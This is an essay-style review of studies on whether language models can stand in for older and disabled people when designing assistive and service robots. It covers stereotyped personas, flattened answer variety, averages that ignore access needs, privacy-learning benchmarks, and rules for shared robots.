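Olatunji, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, introduced 12 people aged 60 to 97 to Stretch, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm. Ten of them had a cognitive impairment, a mobility impairment or both. In a furnished test home in Illinois, the participants watched the robot give reminders and fetch things. They then took a bottle of water from the robot and used the robot for a video call.

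The participants wanted the robot to do routine jobs by itself, such as cleaning, recharging and watching for hazards. They wanted to tell it to fetch a book without steering it. They also hoped it would notice and correct its own mistakes, but wanted to be able to overrule or stop it at any time. One woman with a cognitive impairment wanted it to be faster. A designer who thought only about her diagnosis might not have expected that. A man with a mobility impairment wasn't sure when he could take the bottle from the robot, and wondered whether a small pull would make it let go.

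A researcher secretly steered Stretch with a game controller to simulate a more capable robot that obeyed spoken commands. The participants were therefore judging how much freedom to give a robot that worked as it should. There were few participants, all of them white and most of them comfortable with phones and tablets.

*Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* distinguishes two ways of dividing control between a robot and its user. The robot can suggest an action and wait for the user to agree, which keeps the user in charge but takes a lot of talking. Or it can announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless the user objects, which is less trouble but may make people feel that the robot is taking over.

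For routine jobs, Olatunji and colleagues' participants seem to have wanted something like the second arrangement. That arrangement works only if the person notices the announcement and can object in time. Someone who is deaf might need a light as well as a voice, and someone who doesn't speak needs a button or a gesture that stops the robot. Mistral 7B had chosen low trust for nonspeaking people, so a robot that used such a score to weigh commands would discount objections from people who already find it hard to object.

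### When a model answers as an older person

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Olatunji and colleagues put their questions to a language model. The best recent test of whether models can stand in for older people concerns loneliness. This matters for companion robots because loneliness affects how much company a designer thinks somebody wants. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) uses a 2022 survey of people in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Respondents said how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated, and their answers add up to a score from 3 (least lonely) to 9 (most lonely). Among the 1,720 people compared, who were aged either 18 to 34 or at least 65, the younger group was lonelier in all four countries.

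They had three current models answer the same questions in the role of one adult from a given country and age group, with 50 answers for each of three wordings of the prompt. In separate prompts, they asked the models to estimate how such people's scores were distributed.

| Older people's average score minus younger people's | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
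| Mistral Small 4, in role | 0.93 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, in role | −0.23 | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, in role | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
| Mistral Small 4, estimating the distribution | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating the distribution | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimating the distribution | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 |

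When playing a persona, Mistral reversed the age pattern in every country, though only just in Sweden, and Terra reversed it in Italy and Poland. Both were fairly accurate about young adults but made older adults too lonely. Mistral's older Polish personas averaged 6.27 for loneliness, while real older Poles averaged 4.27. A companion robot that relied on this persona would keep offering company to many people who don't feel lonely. The errors fit the stereotype that old people are lonely, but Li and colleagues point out that their design can't show whether the stereotype caused them.

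DeepSeek's estimates of the loneliness gap between age groups were close partly by luck. It underestimated loneliness in both groups, and in France and Italy the two errors were similar in size, so they almost cancelled out. When answering as an older person, it also gave some unusable answers under one of the three wordings.

It is possible to work out how good a guess can be if it ignores age. If a model gives a single score m for both groups, and m lies between their true averages, the average error is

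(|m − older average| + |m − younger average|) / 2 = half the difference between the averages

For France that is about 0.5 points. No single guess can do better without using age, but a model given someone's age should be able to. When the models answered in role, they failed to do so in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country. Compared with leaving the age out, stating it made Mistral's answers less accurate and DeepSeek's more accurate in all four countries. When the models estimated the distribution instead, they beat the best possible age-blind guess in 11 of the 12 combinations.

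Terra described older people in France and Italy accurately when asked about them, but did much worse when asked to answer as one, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its errors. Its role-play also depended heavily on the prompt. In Sweden, the older adults it played ranged from 1.70 points less lonely than the younger ones to 0.90 points lonelier, depending on which of three nearly identical introductions it received. Designers who want to predict how older users will answer should probably ask the model for the range of their answers instead of having it play one of them, although this test covers only loneliness in four countries.

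Leaving age out is also a problem. Li and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which models' default answers matched the opinions of Americans aged 65 and over less well than those of most other groups. Age can also combine with other characteristics to affect accuracy. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a test by Tan and colleagues in which simulated survey respondents in Singapore were more accurate when they were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

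### Disabled people as labels and as participants

Six of Olatunji and colleagues' participants had mobility impairments, so that study gives some first-hand evidence about disabled people. In most of the tests of models, wheelchair users, blind people and autistic people appear only as words in a prompt. Such tests can miss a lot. For example, Azeem and colleagues' list has three distances but no option for leaving room to pass. A robot that stands "far" from a wheelchair user may still be blocking the only dropped kerb or the doorway they need to go through.

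Their cleaning prompt has a similar gap. It has the model predict whether the owner wants the house very clean, moderately clean or acceptable. Azeem and colleagues cite work on blind people who arrange household objects very carefully so that they can find them again. Even if the model correctly predicted how clean they want the house, a robot that moved things unexpectedly would still be disruptive. Azeem and colleagues add that such needs vary a good deal from person to person, so knowing that an owner is blind isn't enough to determine where things should go.

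Many robot studies have focused on autistic people, but Azeem and colleagues cite two papers that found pervasive discrimination against autistic people in research on robots meant to support them. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025), which reports work with disabled university students, gives one explanation. Designers often treat non-autistic ways of communicating as the standard, without saying so, and build robots around them. The paper also refers to the double empathy problem, the idea that both sides contribute to misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people.

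If that is right, a model asked what "a person" wants from a conversation with a robot may give the non-autistic standard, because the people who wrote about good conversation mostly took that standard for granted. If the question is about "an autistic person", the model may instead repeat what non-autistic people have written about autism. Either answer could differ from what autistic people would say about themselves.

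### Preferences and access needs

People can trade a preference against other things. Someone who likes a robot to keep its distance may put up with it coming closer in a small kitchen. But an access need has to be met before a person can use the room, the service or the robot at all. If a robot in a doorway leaves too little space for a wheelchair user to get past, they can't use the room.

Ratings are a poor way to represent such needs, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a delivery robot waits in the doorway of an office where 100 people work. Ninety-five can step round it and rate its position 4 out of 5. Five use wheelchairs, can't get through, and rate it 1. The average is

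(95 × 4 + 5 × 1) / 100 = 3.85

Even if a model predicted this average perfectly, the robot would still shut five people out. The designer should rule out every waiting place that leaves too little room for a wheelchair, and use predicted ratings only to choose among the rest. The robot can follow that rule for everyone without knowing who uses a wheelchair, so the prompt doesn't need to include that label.

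The same task can involve both a need and a preference. The dependent people in Hong Kong needed help with washing, but they differed on whether they preferred it from a robot or a person. The distance an autistic person wants from a robot could be either a need or a preference. One person may like more space, while another may find a nearby robot so distressing that they have to leave the room. Both may want the same distance, but only the first would accept a compromise, and the robot can't determine from the word "autistic" which of them it is dealing with.

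### Naming the person or naming the need

A designer who mentions a disability in a prompt may get a stereotype back, but leaving it out may produce a robot designed for somebody else. The first risk is better documented. Evidence for the second is mixed, since GPT-4o's default care robot seemed meant for an old or disabled person. The assumed user apparently depends on the robot's job, so a designer can't infer from a result about care robots which user a model will assume for a parcel-delivery robot.

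Language models can show more bias when a robot lets people describe themselves in their own terms instead of offering two genders and a few regions. Azeem and colleagues call this the paradox of inclusion. The models associated "trans man" and "trans woman", but not "man" and "woman", with uncleanliness, and "Iraqi" led to harmful answers more often than "Middle Eastern". The researchers note that people who suspect this is happening may give the robot false information to protect themselves.

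Stating an access need in the prompt, instead of the disability label, often avoids the dilemma. "Put everything back where you found it" gives the robot more useful information than "the owner is blind", and it reveals less about her to anyone who reads the robot's records. "She answers by typing, so wait for her reply" is likewise more useful than "nonspeaking". This doesn't help with preferences, because a description of someone's abilities doesn't show whether they want a robot to bathe them.

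The idea is also only plausible so far, because neither Azeem and colleagues nor Korpan compared a disability label with a description of the person's need. A model could infer blindness from the instruction about putting things back and still apply the stereotype. Researchers could test this by running the same household scenes with no description of the person, with a disability label, and with a stated need, then having blind people judge what the robot proposes in each case.

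### Decisions that should ignore the label

Some uses of a label would be wrong even if the prediction behind them were accurate. Azeem and colleagues argue this about a security robot that rates how dangerous people are. A person's identity doesn't cause them to be a threat, they say, so judging them by a correlation between the two is unjust. They object similarly to using someone's identity to predict how clean they want their home. Treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as gender or disability is direct discrimination, even if the prediction is reliable on average for the group.

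The researchers accept that a robot should sometimes treat people differently. Giving a toddler and a grown man equal portions of food would be unfair, and it makes no sense to send a very short person to fetch something from a high shelf. In the rescue prompt, both models tended to give low priority to groups such as White and able-bodied people. The researchers consider this mostly positive, because disabled people and ethnic minorities are often at greater risk in a disaster.

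One way to decide these cases is to ask whether the label would still matter if the robot were told the relevant need. In a fire, a rescue robot must be told who can't use the stairs, but the word "paralysed" then adds little. The label has no proper use in setting a security rating or choosing a pitying face, because neither responds to a need. Distance falls in between because some labels, such as wheelchair user, affect how much space a person takes up, while others, such as religion, don't.

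Keeping labels away from a model is hard. A robot may overhear them or guess them from a camera image, or a user may mention one incidentally, as when a waiter sends the robot to take the Chinese customer's order. Azeem and colleagues suggest filtering irrelevant characteristics out of such requests, and perhaps allowing robots to make these decisions only in settings where someone has shown that they work properly. If a woman says "I'm blind, so leave my things where they are", the filter would have to remove the mention of her blindness but keep her request.

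## What an average leaves out, and the case for asking the people concerned

A model could be free of stereotypes and predict a group's average preference exactly, and a robot that acted on the prediction could still suit nobody. Suppose that 100 people work in a building where a robot delivers parcels. Seventy of them want it to stop 0.6 metres away from them, and thirty want it to stop 1.4 metres away. The mean is

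(70 × 0.6 + 30 × 1.4) / 100 = 0.84 metres

A robot that stops at the average distance, 0.84 metres, is 24 cm too far from the seventy people who prefer 0.6 metres and 56 cm too close to the thirty who prefer 1.4 metres. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, is 0.6 metres, which suits the seventy but leaves the robot 80 cm too close to the thirty.

| Rule for choosing one distance | Distance | Error for the seventy | Error for the thirty | Average error |
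|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, or most common answer | 0.60 m | 0 cm | 80 cm | 24 cm |
| Mean | 0.84 m | 24 cm | 56 cm | 34 cm |
| Midpoint between the two wishes | 1.00 m | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |
| The more cautious wish | 1.40 m | 80 cm | 0 cm | 56 cm |

Each of these distances is the best one by some standard. The median gives the smallest average error. The mean gives the smallest average squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. The midpoint makes the largest miss as small as possible. Stopping at 1.4 metres is best if it is much worse for a robot to crowd people than to keep too far away. Between 0.6 and 1.4 metres, each centimetre the robot moves back adds a centimetre of error for seventy people and removes one for thirty. If an error on the close side counts k times as much, moving back is worthwhile when

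30k > 70

or when k is more than about 2.3. Better data about preferences can't tell a designer which standard to use, because the choice is about who should put up with the error.

Designers often make this choice without noticing. A prompt that asks for a group's average rating, like the one Strimling and colleagues used, produces the mean, while SayCan's rule of taking the most probable option produces the most common answer. A test that compared predictions with the measured mean would give a model a perfect score for predicting 0.84 metres, even though none of the 100 people asked for that distance.

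It also matters whether the same people are always in the minority. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions that affect a hundred people, who split 70–30 on each one, and it always follows the majority. If the splits are unrelated, each person loses about three times in ten. If the same thirty people are on the losing side every time, perhaps because robots make them nervous, the averages are identical, but those thirty lose all ten times and the others never lose.

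### Answers that vary less than people's

A designer who has a model answer the question a hundred times will find the thirty only if the model's answers vary as much as people's do. Too little variation would be a separate problem from compression between societies, because it concerns disagreement within one group.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four models from 2023 on 16 American identities, including Black women, baby boomers, people with ADHD and people with impaired vision. They recruited 3,200 people and asked them open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society or what they thought about immigration. They then had each model speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 answers per group from each model.

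On nearly every measure, all four models' answers varied less than people's. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three of the five categories the researchers used. Some of the difference may arise because participants sorted their own answers while GPT-3.5 sorted the models', but measures based directly on the text also showed less variety in the models' answers. When asked about being non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one participant explained that "he" and "they" were equally fine. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

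Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn from text. Training uses a penalty called cross-entropy, which is lower the more probability a model gave to the words that actually came next. They argue that this favours the likeliest answer at the expense of the others. The mathematics doesn't quite support them. If 70 per cent of writers give one answer and 30 per cent another, a model that assigns the first answer a probability of p has an average penalty of

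−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7. It rises to 0.93 when p is 0.95, so a model trained on this penalty alone should learn the real split. Later training on human feedback is a more likely cause of the flattening, and the researchers suspect it in the GPT models. But they also found flattening in a model whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training data, so the cause is still uncertain. Their prediction that newer models will have the same problem therefore needs testing.

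They also found misportrayal, their term for a model describing a group as outsiders see it. They had people imitate members of groups they didn't belong to, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to these imitations or to real members' answers. For people with impaired vision, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons on what life is like in America, and in 27 of 48 on political questions. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border.

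This is probably because writers rarely state their own identity, so a text that mentions blindness may well be by someone sighted. This could also help explain why labels bring out stereotypes. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often moved the answers part of the way towards those of real Black men, but no name signals that someone is blind, so a name can't replace that label.

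### Simulated clicks and invented lives

A later test suggests that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2023. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 12 studies that organisations had run on their own websites, apps and diagrams. In them, 3,431 people looked at a picture of a screen and clicked where they would go first to complete a task. The researchers described each sample of people to GPT-4.1 and asked it to estimate how many would click on each part of the screen.

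They measured variety by normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p / ln n

where p is the share of clicks on each of n options. It is 0 if everyone makes the same choice and 1 if the choices are evenly spread. A 70–30 split scores 0.88 and a 95–5 split scores 0.29. The real clicks averaged 0.61 and the simulated ones 0.43. GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched people's in 71 per cent of the 45 tasks, but its overall distribution of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53 per cent. It typically gave one element the overwhelming majority of clicks, whether or not people favoured it. Different personas, less random output and a newer model, GPT-5.2, with step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

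Some of the missing clicks were mistakes by participants, who confused labels that looked alike or clicked on banners they expected to be links. The model largely left these errors out, but someone designing a robot's warning light needs to know about this kind of misunderstanding. The result deserves some caution, since all three researchers work for UXtweak, a company whose platform tests designs on real people. Neither model is current, and the study was not about robots.

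The obvious remedy of giving each simulated person a fuller life can make the simulated opinions less accurate. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with personas that had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from American census data. They then had models add incomes and jobs, then political views and hobbies, and finally whole life stories, producing about a million personas in all. The more the models invented, the more the simulated opinions differed from real ones. With the richest personas, one model predicted that every state would vote Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. The invented people also tended to prefer the more environmentally friendly car, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. A detailed persona of a robot's future owner may therefore predict the owner's expectations less accurately than a bare one, unless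 the details come from a real person.

### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that future models couldn't replace people even if they reproduced a group's answers perfectly, including minority answers and mistakes. The no-substitute view is based on this critique.

Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals for using models in place of human participants, including three commercial products. The promised benefits were speed (14 proposals), lower costs (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protection for people from harmful studies (six). One proposal estimated that a model would cost about a thirtieth as much as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously but think models serve most of them badly. Models invent facts, represent minority opinions poorly and can't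 supply reaction times or facial expressions. They also keep the attitudes of the period their training text comes from. A model trained before 2018, for example, couldn't have predicted how the Cambridge Analytica scandal would change social media users' concerns about privacy.

Better technology might remove these obstacles, so Agnew and colleagues base their argument on the purpose of participation. In their view, representing people requires a developer to find out what they need and respond when it changes, and including them requires giving them some power. Participants can withhold data, walk out, complain, or tell a regulator that a study is unethical. Simulated participants can't do any of this, so the developer gains whatever influence the real people would have had, and those people never agreed to the arrangement.

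A further objection is that a researcher can interpret a person's answer only because she can imagine being in that person's place. If an alien pressed 2 on a seven-point scale, she would have no grounds for calling it a preference. Agnew and colleagues accept that models, unlike aliens, learned from people, but they doubt that a researcher can put herself in a model's place in any useful sense. This objection matters more to a psychologist than to a designer who only wants to know where a robot should stop. The designer could use a model's predictions without this kind of understanding if they kept proving right.

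The argument about power is harder to answer because it applies even when the prediction is perfect. A model could correctly predict that wheelchair users want the delivery robot out of the doorway, and the designer could move it. But the wheelchair users might have preferred not to have the robot in the building at all, and nobody would have asked them. Wang and colleagues compare simulating disabled people to an older research practice in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind people.

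But the same argument counts against much of ordinary HRI research. People who rate a few videos for a few dollars also have almost no power over the robot, and Agnew and colleagues criticise such shallow participation too. Paid raters can at least refuse, or write a comment that raises something the researcher hadn't thought of. Agnew and colleagues concede that some communities might be glad to leave the work to a model, but a developer would have to ask those communities to know.

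### Pilots and first guesses

Defenders of simulation can accept most of these criticisms and make a narrower claim. Wang and colleagues themselves see a place for models in pilot studies and in research where taking part would distress people or cost too much.

*UnexpectedParrots* describes a tool for pilot studies. A researcher submits a draft study, a language model answers it as 50 invented people, and the software searches the model's reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently. One draft asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past month. Personas who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognise it, while those who knew more answered "often". The question therefore measured confidence in recognising AI-made content as well as exposure to it. The personas don't need to be accurate for this to work, because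 a question that people can read in several incompatible ways is a bad question even if the readings came from a model.

The tool's developers compared its criticisms with those from human pilots and from a model that reviewed the design without simulating anyone. The simulations produced more new criticisms, and of higher quality. Twelve researchers tried the tool on their own studies and found it useful. Its criticisms often matched problems they had otherwise discovered only by piloting with people.

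*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* describes a related tool, which turns a published study into a program that simulated participants can work through. A researcher can then find a missing instruction or a faulty condition before paying human participants. Twelve social scientists tried the tool and together reviewed 98 problems that it had flagged in its reconstructions. They valued it for prototyping but stressed that its results can't substitute for human evidence.

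These uses are sound because the conclusions are about a questionnaire or procedure, so the researcher can check them by reading it. A simulation that finds no problems is much less useful. If 50 simulated people all understand a question in the same way, the cause may be flattening, and Kuric and colleagues found that models miss some real misunderstandings.

Using a prediction as a first guess about people is riskier, because the guess becomes the answer if nobody follows it up. Following it up needn't take many people. In the building with the parcel robot, the chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one of the thirty is approximately

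1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 83 per cent for five people and 97 per cent for ten. Ten short conversations would almost certainly reveal that some people want much more room. Random samples are less dependable for small groups. Ten people would miss a group that makes up 5 per cent of the building about 60 per cent of the time, so a designer who wants to hear from wheelchair users has to seek them out.

### Learning from the person in the house

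Once a robot is in use, it can learn from the person it serves. Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, tested how much this helps with privacy at home. They prepared 50 scenes in which a household robot sees or overhears something private. They asked 62 people open questions about what the robot might do next and turned the replies into options, adding a few of their own. Then 450 Americans judged three scenes each, choosing, for instance, whether the robot should tell people it had collected data, how long it should keep the data, and who should be able to see it. Ten models answered the same questions.

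When the prompt described only the scene, six of the models chose the more private option for every two-way question. This agreed with people 86.8 per cent of the time, but it was wrong whenever someone preferred the less restrictive option. A second measure, macro F1, exposes the failure. For each kind of answer,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's choices of that answer that were right, and recall is the share of people's choices of it that the model got. A model that always chooses privacy has a precision of 0.868 and a recall of 1 for the private answer, which gives an F1 of 0.93. Its F1 for the other answer is 0. Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.46, and the six models scored just that.

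Sullivan and colleagues then added information about each participant to the prompt. The table shows the average change for the ten models, in percentage points.

| Added to the prompt | Agreement, two-way questions | Macro F1, two-way questions | Macro F1, questions with more options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's general attitudes to privacy | +0.3 | +2.4 | +1.7 |
| How sensitive the person found the scene | −16.7 | +5.0 | +5.9 |
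| Both | −6.1 | +5.5 | +5.3 |
| Both, with the person's choices in one other scene | −1.3 | +19.9 | +22.6 |

Describing a person's attitudes to the model did little to improve its predictions, but showing it what the person had chosen in a single scene helped a great deal. This is a reason to prefer a robot that remembers its owner's last decision over one that has a long profile of her.

Much of the gain may have come from copying. Grok 3, the best model overall, repeated all of the person's two-way answers from the example in 89.8 per cent of scenes. A rule that reused someone's last answers without any language model might have done nearly as well. The example could also make predictions worse. Llama 4 Scout's agreement on the two-way questions fell from 86.8 to 74.5 per cent. In one case, Grok's predictions became too relaxed about privacy when the example came from a person who had found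 the scene only mildly sensitive. The human answers also have a weakness, because participants responded as the characters in the scenes, not as themselves.

The strict default is defensible as a starting point, because a user can tell the robot to be less discreet, but nobody can take back a secret it has passed on. Like keeping 1.4 metres away from everyone, it favours the people with most to lose from a mistake. Its drawback is that some data is worth keeping, such as a recording the user asked for.

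Some earlier tidying robots learned where things usually go by averaging over many households, which does not help someone who keeps shirts on a shelf when most people use a drawer. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) instead had the user give a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarised these as a rule, that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and applied it to new clothes. In 96 scenarios that the researchers created, with four to ten examples each, it chose the right place for 91.2 per cent of new objects. A real robot using the method put away 85.0 per cent of objects correctly.

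The four examples also fit a different rule, that all socks go in the drawer and only shirts are sorted by colour. Under that rule black socks would go in the drawer, but the model sent them to the closet. Asking the user where black socks go would have shown which rule was right. Because the rule is an ordinary sentence, the user can also read it and spot a mistake before the robot puts anything away.

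### What the user pays

Supplying the examples and answers that these models learn from takes work. In the TidyBot scenarios, the model received two examples for every place where things could go, and each participant in the privacy study answered 15 questions per scene. People won't fill in a form for every new situation at home, so a robot there would have to learn from their remarks and reactions. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder than learning from multiple-choice answers.

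The work of correcting robots also falls mostly on people whom the default doesn't suit. If every delivery robot starts at 0.6 metres, the seventy never have to say anything, while the thirty have to correct each new robot after it comes 0.8 metres too close. Someone who has difficulty speaking, or who dislikes making a fuss, may just put up with it. A robot that learns quickly makes a bad default less harmful, but its makers still have to decide whom the default will suit at the first meeting.

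Another drawback is that a robot can't learn what its owner considers private without keeping some record of her private life. Many of the more capable models run on a company's servers, where the provider may store requests for a time. A small model could run at home, but Mistral 7B, the smallest one tested, did worst when given only the scene. With an example, it agreed with 86.5 per cent of people's two-way answers but still had the lowest macro F1 of the ten models. Sullivan and colleagues suggest telling users plainly where their data goes, or training small models specifically for privacy decisions.

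### When people share a robot and disagree

A robot that can tell people apart can resolve some disagreements by treating each person differently, such as by stopping 0.6 metres from one and 1.4 metres from another. Other disagreements remain because everyone has to share one outcome. The camera in a shared kitchen is either on or off, and a robot with one pair of arms has to help somebody first.

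In *Designing for Disagreement*, Ng (2026) proposes a way to handle the second kind. Reasonable people disagree about whether a robot should put urgent needs, queue order or vulnerable people first. A hidden default would settle the question without anyone noticing, while letting every user change it would invite pressure and quarrels, often when somebody needs help quickly. In Ng's design, the organisation that runs the robot approves a short list of rules in advance, and authorised staff choose one for a particular time and place. When the robot makes people wait, it tells them which rule it is following, and they can challenge the decision.

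Ng's example is a guide robot in a crowded passage between a railway station and a shopping centre. Staff have chosen to put urgent needs first. A tourist asks for directions at almost the same moment as a distressed person reports a lost wallet. The robot helps the distressed person first, tells the tourist which rule it is applying, and promises to come back. The tourist can object by speaking, pressing a button or contacting an operator. A tourist who objects gets a short explanation and can ask for a member of staff, but the objection doesn't change the rule for everyone else. The robot records the rule, the delay, the objection and the result for later review.

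The proposal suits a station better than a home. A family has no authorised staff, so the person who set up the robot would probably choose the rule. In a care home, the managers would write the list that residents had to live with. Unless the managers involved them earlier, residents could object only to individual decisions after the robot had made them. They would have more power than under a silent default, but much less than Agnew and colleagues have in mind.

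Ng has not tested the design. The planned experiments would compare a hidden default, a visible rule, and a visible rule with a way to object, and would check whether people can use the objection process when in a hurry. Ng expects objecting to be harder for some users than for others. If a care home's records contained no objections from residents with dementia, the managers couldn't conclude that those residents were content. They would have to ask the residents, or someone who knows them well.
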